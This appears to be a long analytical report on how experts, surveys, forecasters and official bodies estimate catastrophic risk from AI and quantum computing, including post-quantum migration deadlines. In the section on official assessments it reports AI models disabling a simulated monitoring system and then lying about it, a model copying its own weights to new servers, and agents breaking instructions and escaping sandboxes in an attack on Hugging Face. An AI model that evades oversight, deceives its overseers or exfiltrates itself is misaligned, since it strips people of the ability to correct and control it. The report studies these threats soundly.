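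The form may also have raised the estimates. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which AI Impacts' question doesn't require. They also had to choose from seven ranges, and an unsure person might have been drawn to the middle one, "roughly a coin flip". Someone who put the risk at one in a million could only choose "under 5%", which the analysis counted as 2.5%.

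The talk, discussion and audience questions took about an hour. Afterwards the mean was 56.9%, and the median had moved from the 40–60% range to 60–80%. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. The audience may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Still, the pattern fits the 2022 tournament, where months of argument hardly moved people who already had a view. Newcomers' estimates are more like first impressions, and many of the AI researchers who answered the 2023 survey were new to this question.

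### Forecasters' record

Accuracy in the tournament so far gives little reason to favor either experts or superforecasters when their estimates conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. Both clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public.

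Superforecasters underestimated AI progress much more than the experts did. They had given the actual results on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with 0.32 million for the superforecasters. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

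The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their estimates of every long-term risk it examined. The most accurate forecasters did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction, so short-range accuracy does not show which of those estimates deserve more trust.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's forecasts put extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, while the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. But the pattern disappeared when the institute scored predictions about the world instead, which weakens the argument for trusting the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts.

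The superforecasters' surprise at AI progress is a reason to doubt their lowest risk estimates, which depended partly on AGI being unlikely for decades. It is a much weaker reason to doubt their view that humanity would probably survive AGI.

People who worry about AI have also shown they can forecast its development. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. Most were recruited through an AI newsletter and X, and three-quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

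| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
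| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted AI's results on most tests of ability well, but were much worse at predicting what AI did in the world. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Extinction would be an effect on the world, so the weaker part of their record is the relevant part. They also erred in both directions, underestimating revenue and the biological danger but greatly overestimating public concern.

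Those who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so these results don't favor either group. Forecasts of that date may also reflect habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes a historical tendency to place AGI about 15–25 years away, whatever the current year. In 2023, the researchers forecast 2047, which was 24 years away.

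### From short-range questions to extinction

Nobody can check forecasts of human extinction the way a weather forecaster can check how often it rained after hundreds of forecasts of a 70% chance. In the tournament, the median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters, which implies a 97% and a 99.62% chance of avoiding it. The second chance is only 1.03 times the first, so humanity's survival would be only very weak evidence that the superforecasters' estimate was better. It would take more than a hundred separate centuries like this one, all without an extinction, for the evidence to favor their estimate by 20 to 1.

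The tournament's short-range questions also favored cautious forecasts, an approach that could fail for existential threats. Individual forecasters couldn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would also correctly predict human survival every year until a catastrophe, so its record wouldn't show that the catastrophe was unlikely.

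Someone who updates their beliefs sensibly and avoids wishful thinking on small questions will probably still reason better about large ones than someone who doesn't. But part of a superforecaster's skill is finding similar past cases and adjusting from them, and forecasters disagree about which cases resemble a machine more capable than people. Possible comparisons, such as electricity and the arrival of humans on other continents, suggest very different risks.

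Very low estimates are also especially vulnerable to undetected mistakes. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) works out this problem formally. The median superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million. Suppose a forecaster with that estimate allows a 5% chance that their general picture of AI is badly wrong, and a 1% risk of extinction if it is. That alone adds 0.05%, or 500 times the original estimate. A 5% estimate is less vulnerable, because even with a 10% chance that the reasoning behind it is worthless, the overall risk would be between 4.5% and 14.5%. This is a good reason to distrust an estimate of one in a million, but it doesn't suggest that the true figure is 5%.

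### A percentage that wasn't a probability

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* expects repeated panels to improve on one-off surveys because they can follow how the same people change their minds. But in the main example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the announced result for one of the most interesting questions did not match what the panelists were asked. In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question instead described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of the panelists would choose each one at the end of 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

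Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is:

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% + 8% = 26%

She will answer 10% if she instead gives the most likely share, and 20% if she misreads the question as one about probability. The same belief can therefore produce three different answers, and a reader can't work out the belief from the answer alone. The question was easy to misread because it ran to more than three pages, and at least one respondent later said he had misread it.

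The institute's wording was sensible because it makes the forecasts possible to score. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count how the panelists voted. After readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. That is accurate but far less useful for judging how likely rapid progress is.

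The panelists also had to choose among the three scenarios, with no option for "none of these". Even in the slow scenario, AI does about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots load dishwashers. A panelist who expected much less progress still had to count the slow scenario as the best match, and might have thought of it as the normal case.

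The mistake affected one of 18 questions in that report, but not the panel's later estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress. Because of it, nobody can use the 23% to combine those estimates into one overall risk.

### Agreement among language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general extinction question, word for word. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% fell between 0% and 70%.

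The near-agreement among the 241 respondents counts for less because, as Kauk says, their answers are "not independent judgments". Developers train their models on much of the same text, which probably includes the published polls. In 18% of their explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or something similar. Developers also shape their models' answers in later training.

More expensive models, which are usually more capable, tended to give higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk considers the possibility that better models' estimates reflect information about their own abilities, but the study can't show this. Newer models also agreed more closely with one another, which could result from more overlap in their training data rather than better judgment.

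A simple formula shows how little such agreement may be worth. If *n* people make errors of similar size, and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, their average is about as reliable as that of this many independent people:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the correlation between answers is 0.5, 241 answers provide about as much information as two independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but it could easily be high for models trained on the same polls.

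By the same formula, with a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,321 researchers would be worth about ten independent judges. They read the same news and work in the same field, and some had probably seen headlines about the 5% from the year before. The organizers of the 2022 tournament gave participants earlier expert estimates as background. The language models may also have spread old estimates, because people now ask them about the risk and get back a version of the old surveys. If a future poll of researchers finds a median of 10%, it will be hard to tell how much of that reflects new thinking.

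### The weight of a median of 5%

The 5% median is good evidence about researchers' opinions. The survey shows that some people who work on AI worry about extinction, which people used to deny. That would still be true if the researchers who didn't answer were considerably less worried and the true median were 2%.

The survey is much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. A small change in the question moved the figure from 5% to 10%, so a difference of that size means little. The figure for literal extinction is probably lower, by an unknown amount. The experiment with odds suggests the error could be far larger, though so far this has been found only among members of the public.

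How much this matters depends on the decision. Someone who accepts Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% would find the danger unacceptable even if the researchers' figure of 5% were ten times too high. For someone whose limit is 6%, whether the danger is acceptable could depend on which of two reasonable wordings the survey used. The 5% figure can support a case for studying the danger seriously and taking precautions that would also make sense at 1%, but not a calculation that needs the right answer to within a factor of two.

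AI Impacts could reduce some of this uncertainty without much extra work. It already randomly assigns researchers different question wordings, so in its next survey it could ask some for a percentage and others for "1 in X", and show the examples to only some of each group.

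## What experts and agencies warn about in quantum computing

Quantum computing experts have mostly been asked when someone will build a machine that can break today's encryption, which is a narrower question than AI researchers face. Intelligence agencies worry about the same thing. Their warnings became much more urgent in December 2026 because of a discovery that came from AI, not from a quantum computer.

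### How Shor's algorithm breaks encryption

Two computers that have never been in contact have no shared secret password, so they rely on public-key encryption. Each side has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which it never reveals. A browser and a bank's website agree on a secret key for their session this way. A phone uses related mathematics to check that a software update carries its manufacturer's digital signature. Governments use public-key encryption to protect their messages.

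In RSA, one of the most common encryption systems, the public key contains a number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who finds the two primes can work out the private key. Multiplying them takes an instant, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a practical time if their product is 2,048 bits long, or about 617 digits.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a way for a quantum computer to do it. His algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for example:

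1. Pick a smaller number that shares no factor with 21, such as 2.
2. Divide the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and so on) by 21 and keep the remainders. They are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, 1, and then the same six again, so the pattern has length 6.
3. Halve that length and raise 2 to the result: 2³ = 8.
4. Take the numbers on either side of 8, which are 7 and 9. The largest number that divides both 7 and 21 is 7, and the largest that divides both 9 and 21 is 3. These are the factors.

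This works because 7 × 9 = 63 is a multiple of 21, so 7 and 9 must contain the factors of 21 between them. If a starting number doesn't reveal the factors, the computer tries another.

An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the length of the pattern. For a 617-digit number, that length may itself have hundreds of digits. A quantum computer can put a vast number of powers into superposition and calculate all their remainders together. Reading the result then would give only one random remainder, which is useless, so the computer first applies the quantum Fourier transform. This makes answers that don't fit the pattern cancel out and those that do fit reinforce each other. An ordinary computer can then work out the length from the result, perhaps after a few attempts.

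The *Quantum Threat Report* from NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, describes the speed-up as exponential. A variant of the algorithm breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main family of public-key systems. With a large enough quantum computer, an attacker could read private messages, pose as a bank, or sign a malicious update that phones would accept as genuine.

### Why symmetric encryption is less exposed

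Symmetric encryption, which uses the same secret key to lock and unlock data, protects most of what people store and send. Its keys contain no repeating pattern for Shor's algorithm to find. Grover's search algorithm would still weaken symmetric encryption, as Mosca and Piani explain in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*.

For a 128-bit key, Grover's algorithm reduces the work of a key search from 2¹²⁸ steps to the square root of that, 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. With a 256-bit key, the attacker needs 2¹²⁸ steps again. Doubling the key length is therefore enough, and many systems already use 256-bit keys.

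Computers, however, usually agree on their symmetric key by a public-key method. An attacker who recorded that exchange and can break it gets the symmetric key without having to search for it. A file on a well-encrypted disk might be safe from a quantum computer, while a copy sent over the internet might not be.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

Attackers can copy and store encrypted messages today, then read them once a suitable quantum computer exists, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries "are already collecting encrypted information" to decrypt later.

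Signatures are different because a quantum computer built in 2040 can't forge an update for a phone discarded in 2030. But some equipment lasts for decades, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later.

Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Waterloo, devised a rule for deciding when to start replacing encryption. An organization adds the years its data must stay secret to the years it needs to replace its encryption. If the total is greater than the years until a quantum computer can break its current encryption, some of its data is at risk.

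Suppose the data must stay secret for 10 years and the migration takes 7. The total is 17 years. If the machine arrives in 12, attackers could read some of the data for 5 years while it still matters:

| Data sent in | Must stay secret until | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 10 | 0 |
| Year 2 | Year 12 | 0 |
| Year 5 | Year 15 | 3 |
| Year 7, just before migration ends | Year 17 | 5 |

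In this example, data the organization sends today is safe, but data sent after year 2 is at risk. The organization would have to finish migrating within two years to avoid all exposure. The rule describes the worst case because it assumes that somebody has copied the data and will decrypt it. It also requires an arrival date for the quantum computer, which nobody knows.

### The timeline survey

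The best-known attempt to estimate that date is an annual survey that Mosca and his colleague Marco Piani have run since 2019 for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organization that studies financial risk. The newest edition, dated March 2026, had 26 respondents from universities and companies, including Shor. For the main question, which has not changed since the survey began, the experts estimate how likely it is that someone will build a quantum machine "able to factorize a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours" within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years.

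The 10- and 15-year averages come from Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The 20-year result comes from security consultant Marin Ivezic's review of that edition, which has the same title (Ivezic, 2026). The five-year figure is from the previous edition and appears in Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*.

| Period | Result | Edition |
|---|---|---|
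| 5 years | About 14% on average, at the high end | 2024 |
| 10 years | 28–49% on average | 2025 |
| 15 years | 51–70% on average | 2025 |
| 20 years | 92% of experts chose "about 50%" or higher | 2025 |

A range such as 28–49% looks like a margin of error, but it isn't one. The experts chose from seven ranges of probability, and the two figures are averages of the bottoms and the tops of the ranges they chose. The middle option, "about 50%", covers everything from 30% to 70%, so an expert who believed 35% would count among the 92% in the last row. Ivezic gives enough detail to reconstruct the answers for 10 years:

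| Probability within 10 years | Experts |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 7 |
| 5–30% | 6 |
| 30–70% | 7 |
| 70–95% | 4 |
| 95–99% | 1 |
| Above 99% | 1 |

The averages of the low and high ends of these ranges match the published figures to within a percentage point. The experts disagree considerably. Seven think such a machine is very unlikely within ten years, six think it is likely, and the median estimate is around 30%.

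### How reliable the timeline is

Mosca is chief executive of evolutionQ, and Piani is a senior analyst there. The firm sells products and services that protect clients against quantum computers, and the 2024 edition declares this as a potential conflict of interest. The probabilities come from the respondents, most of whom work at universities, so the firm's interest is more likely to affect the choice of experts and the tone of the conclusions than the estimates. Mosca and Piani write that many organizations may already face "an intolerable level of risk", but the experts' estimated dates alone can't establish that.

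Ivezic, who runs a consulting firm in this field, also objects that the number of respondents has fallen from 37 in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in the newest edition, so a few people can noticeably change the averages. He adds that none of the 26 is based in China, although the respondents consider it the country most likely to challenge North America's lead.

The high-end average for 10 years rose from 34% to 49% between the last two editions, and the low-end average rose from 19% to 28%. Some of that could come from the change in who answered. If the panel had lost six people who had all answered 5%, that by itself would have raised the high-end average to about 41%. This extreme case would explain about half of that increase, so at least some of the rest is probably a real change of opinion.

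The experts had reason to change their minds, because estimates of the hardware needed to break RSA-2048 had fallen. In 2019, researchers estimated that it would take about 20 million physical qubits. In May 2025, Craig Gidney of Google lowered the estimate to less than one million. Ivezic reports that a later design, the Pinnacle Architecture, lowered it to less than 100,000 under aggressive assumptions, but too late for the survey. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, puts the best machines of 2026 at about 1,000–1,200 physical qubits. The estimated requirement has therefore fallen from roughly 18,000 times as many qubits as those machines have to about 900 times, or perhaps 90 times if the Pinnacle assumptions hold.

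That theoretical improvement came from better algorithms and error correction, and the remaining gap is large. The qubits would also have to be accurate enough and work together long enough to finish the calculation. But Ivezic says breaking elliptic-curve systems takes only about half as many physical qubits as breaking RSA, and the survey doesn't cover those systems. Most of the 22 experts who commented on secret research thought it could change the timeline by two years or more.

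### Replacing the encryption

Post-quantum cryptography runs on existing devices and uses mathematical problems that researchers believe are hard for both quantum and ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began choosing methods in 2016 and issued its first standards in 2024. Two of the main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

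Governments have set deadlines for moving to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that an executive order moved the US federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Alexander Martin (2026) gives the British dates in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

| Who | What must happen | Deadline | Source |
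|---|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases use quantum-resistant algorithms | From 1 January 2027 | Otto |
| Google | Complete its own migration | 2029 | Otto |
| US federal government | Complete the transition | 2030 | Otto |
| Britain | Migrate the highest-priority systems | End of 2030 | Martin |
| EU critical infrastructure | Complete the transition | End of 2030 | Ivezic |
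| Canadian federal government | Migrate high-priority systems | End of 2031 | Ivezic |

Post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, according to Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). People with up-to-date phones and browsers get it without doing anything. But *Quantum Horizon* found that none of the twenty largest cryptocurrencies was fully post-quantum, and old industrial or military equipment may not accept new software.

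An organization that meets the 2030 deadlines may still have acted too late to protect some of its data. If it uses the old encryption in late 2030 to send a message that must stay secret for ten years, that encryption must hold until late 2040. That is close to the survey's 15-year mark, by which the experts on average see a 51–70% chance that a code-breaking quantum computer will exist.

Mosca and Piani warn that a rushed migration could introduce mistakes that attackers can exploit with ordinary computers, which is a reason to start early rather than wait.

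### The findings of December 2026

Two separate AI discoveries about cryptography became public in the same week, and many people confused them. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the standards meant to replace today's encryption. Anthropic said the attack, which would require a quantum computer, posed no practical danger but left the company "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

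Two days later, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some systems currently in use, but did not say which. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the call. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, whose company had been briefed, suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards. He advised people to assume the problem affected anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography.

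The NSA and two other US agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), the mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge how serious the problem was.

On Thursday, Whitehouse confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from the one Anthropic had published on Monday. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it and said people shouldn't worry about their bank accounts. His agency kept its 2030 deadline but stressed it was not optional. The NCSC had called for "urgent action" in its own announcement, though its chief executive, Richard Horne, recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

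On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI gave more details in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said that their researchers had each discovered weaknesses in some of the internet's current cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there, and they do not extend to NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies now plan to finish their own migration in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They are withholding their methods. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) credits the discoveries to the models themselves.

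These discoveries were made without a quantum computer. Whitehouse declined to say whether an attacker would need one to exploit them, and the answer is not public. If an ordinary computer is enough, the number of qubits in the best quantum computers is no longer a reliable guide to how much time is left, and Mosca's rule should be applied with an earlier date for any data that depends on the affected algorithms.

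Two companies reached similar findings separately, which is good evidence that the weaknesses are real. The British confirmation adds less than it seems to, because the NCSC learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. Outsiders can't yet judge how serious the discovery is, but the advice is sensible either way, because the old systems have a weakness that worries the people who have seen it, while the known attack on the new ones is theoretical. The two discoveries are also a reason to build systems whose encryption is easy to replace again.

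The week was also a mild test of the fear that doubt about encryption alone could cause social collapse. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply, and shares in cybersecurity companies rose. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that people did not need to hoard food and that "the world is not ending". The alarm mainly affected cryptocurrency prices, though a successful attack on banks would be a much harder test.

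### No probability of extinction

The surveys and tournaments that produced estimates of extinction risk from AI contain no such estimate for quantum computing. Mosca and Piani's survey has none either. The 2024 edition covered hardware types, dates, experimental milestones, funding and the race between countries, but not human extinction.

The 28–49% is therefore the probability that a machine will exist, and it would be a serious mistake to quote it beside the AI researchers' median of 5% as if quantum computing were the greater danger. To estimate the existential risk from quantum computing, someone would have to put a probability on every later step, up to a war that ends humanity. Expertise in building quantum computers gives the respondents no special insight into how wars start or end. The possibility that quantum simulation could help people make weapons would need separate estimates.

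The people who warn most urgently about quantum computers describe harms much smaller than an existential catastrophe, although the lack of an estimate of existential risk doesn't mean the risk is zero. The NSA says that delay exposes sensitive information, raises costs and disrupts critical systems. Mosca and Piani warn of "severe failures in cyber-systems", caused by attacks or by a loss of trust. They also mention suggestions of an effort like the Manhattan Project to build a code-breaking machine, but the comparison is mainly about the size of the engineering challenge rather than destructive power.

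The business press often uses looser language. Weldon (2025), in *Full-Scale Quantum Computing May Be Years Away. Risk Mitigation Can't Wait*, refers to quantum computing's "perceived existential implications" and compares it to Y2K, "but with far more severe consequences". Y2K was the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. The comparison is useful because both problems involve a huge repair job that organizations are tempted to postpone. But programmers in 1999 knew the exact deadline, and a computer failure would usually have been obvious, whereas an organization whose secrets were copied in 2026 may never find out.

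## What official and institutional risk assessments conclude

Unlike a poll, which collects people's conclusions, a risk assessment is supposed to show the reasoning behind a conclusion. It should identify a hazard, explain how it could cause harm, estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm, and state how uncertain those estimates are. Many of the official documents cited in the debate about AI do only some of this, and two of the best-known are polls.

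### An assessment and a poll

In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton had to consider whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Physicists working on the bomb studied the question by calculation rather than by a vote. The hazard was that nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release heat, and the route to disaster was that this heat would make more nuclei fuse. They calculated that the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it. Their written analysis still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

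Anyone who doubted the result could check the calculation for mistakes, which wouldn't have been possible with a poll of the same physicists. But nobody has an equation for whether an AI will escape human control, so AI assessors have to rely on laboratory tests, incidents and expert opinion. They can identify which steps towards a catastrophe are supported by evidence, but they can't calculate the risk.

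### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February with guidance from over 100 experts, is the most thorough official assessment of loss of control. It defines loss of control as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This would require AI that has the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity.

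They found early signs of these abilities, mostly in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and their attempts at deception usually failed in basic ways or were noticed. A real loss of control would require many such abilities to work together for a long time.

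A harmful tendency could arise by accident. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location, because it had learned the wrong goal. An AI's environment also matters, because an AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that the AI systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They gave no probability of it for future systems. They wrote that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

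This account of the disagreement is more credible because the senior advisers included both Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who are very worried about AI, and Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who have criticized such worries. The advisers don't have to agree with every sentence. They would have had trouble agreeing on a number, and averaging their views would have hidden the disagreement.

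The reassurance about current systems has become outdated faster than the other findings. It depended partly on AI agents losing track of long tasks, and Bengio and colleagues noted that the length of tasks agents could handle was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in just under two years. If it doubles every four months, the faster end of a range quoted by a United Nations panel in July, tenfold growth takes about 13 months.

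*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) suggests tracking warning signs such as resistance to shutdown and the ability to self-replicate. It also treats the experiments as evidence about individual abilities, but not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. It includes gradual disempowerment, which Bengio and colleagues mostly discuss in a separate chapter on human autonomy. An assessment of sudden loss of control could therefore be correct but still miss one route to existential catastrophe.

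### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The executive summary doesn't define "catastrophic" or mention extinction. It first gives examples of novices using AI for fraud, cyberattacks and biotechnology, then cites the lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems.

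According to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), the panel's message was that there is no guarantee AI won't cause catastrophic harm. That is a fair criticism of the available safety methods, but it gives little indication of how likely such harm is. An engineer may be unable to guarantee that an old bridge will stand for another year and still think it probably will.

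In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to the brief, a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. These are essentially the three factors in the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the panel, so the two documents are not fully independent.

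They also define "loss of control" differently. In the UN brief, it means people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face attack comes much closer to meeting that definition than the stricter one in the International AI Safety Report, because people stopped the agents and recovery was possible. Someone who combines the UN's finding with the other report's definition could wrongly conclude that an irreversible loss of control had already begun. The UN brief does not predict a severe loss of control, nor does it treat uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

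*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) objects that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery inside the model, and favors holding companies liable by established means. The panel did say that the immediate lesson was about neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned about the agents' goals. Poor oversight, like the leaky sandboxes Yann LeCun complained about, explains how the agents got out better than it explains why they broke their instructions. A more capable system might also get past better security.

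### RAND on catastrophe and extinction

RAND has published two relevant studies. It wrote the first, the 2024 *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, for the US Department of Homeland Security under a law requiring the government to examine threats to civilization. The assessment covers AI alongside asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, severe pandemics and rapid climate change. RAND concluded that AI could worsen other dangers, disrupt economies and governments, and possibly lead to human disempowerment. It gave no probability for an AI catastrophe.

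The second study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in May 2025 and addressed the narrower question of whether AI could kill everyone. RAND's Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he found pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom. The researchers therefore examined how AI might use familiar dangers. The Sociable lists the three routes as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately making the climate unlivable).

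Nuclear war looked the least likely to cause human extinction. Even if every warhead exploded, some people would probably survive the blasts, the fallout and the cold that followed, because humans are so numerous and widely scattered. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that pandemics were a bigger threat. The researchers could not rule out a pandemic causing extinction, although this would be extremely hard to achieve. A disease that killed 99.99% of 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000, the threshold for extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament, it would have to kill about 99.99994%.

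The researchers also could not rule out that an AI might cause human extinction through geoengineering. Some industrial gases trap thousands of times more heat than the same amount of carbon dioxide, and an AI that secretly had enormous quantities made and released might overheat the planet. The researchers considered ordinary climate change much less likely to cause extinction.

By any of these routes, the study found, an AI would need to meet four conditions:

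- have the goal of causing extinction
- control the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection
- keep working without people to maintain it, so that it could finish off the survivors

This is the most useful assessment of the step from lost control to extinction, because each condition gives people something to watch for or prevent, such as by keeping AI out of nuclear command systems or monitoring the production of dangerous gases. But the first condition is narrower than the usual argument, in which an AI might kill people as a side effect of pursuing another goal. The study also examined only three routes, so it can't show that every route is equally hard.

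The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI in control of humanity would have billions of years to drive it extinct. The AI could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext. The Observatory argues that past genocides show that killing a population is easy for whoever controls it.

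The Observatory's reply is strong if humanity has already lost control completely, but RAND found that part very difficult. Past genocides also relied on killers who expected to survive. The two sides mostly address different questions, since RAND asked how an AI could exterminate people who might notice and resist, and the Observatory asked what would happen once they no longer could. Losing that ability permanently would already be an existential catastrophe.

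### A national register and a global ranking

Britain's National Risk Register helps the government and emergency services plan for disasters. It rates each danger by the likelihood and impact of a reasonable worst-case scenario within the next few years. The 2025 edition concentrates on acute risks, such as a pandemic or the failure of the national electricity grid. The government treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure that can make acute emergencies worse, and has published a separate analysis of chronic risks.

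The register is poorly suited to assessing extinction risk. Its highest impact level starts at roughly 1,000 deaths in Britain, so a very bad flood and human extinction could appear in the same row. Its short time horizon would also exclude a catastrophe expected in 2050. The absence of an AI takeover from the grid therefore mainly reflects the register's purpose, not a judgment about how likely a takeover is.

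The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* has a much longer horizon, but its rankings come from a poll in which more than 1,300 people from business, government, universities and other organizations rated the severity of 33 risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 30th for the next two years and fifth for the next ten, the largest rise of any risk.

The change in rank is striking, but ranks don't measure probability. A risk can rise to fifth because it got worse or because others came to look milder. "Adverse outcomes" could also mean anything from unemployment to extinction, and the survey did not measure how likely respondents thought extinction was. The result does show that a broad group of leaders expects AI to cause serious trouble within a decade.

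### Toby Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord did what most official assessors avoid and put a number on each danger. His figures are for an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Cause | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen dangers created by people | 1 in 30 |
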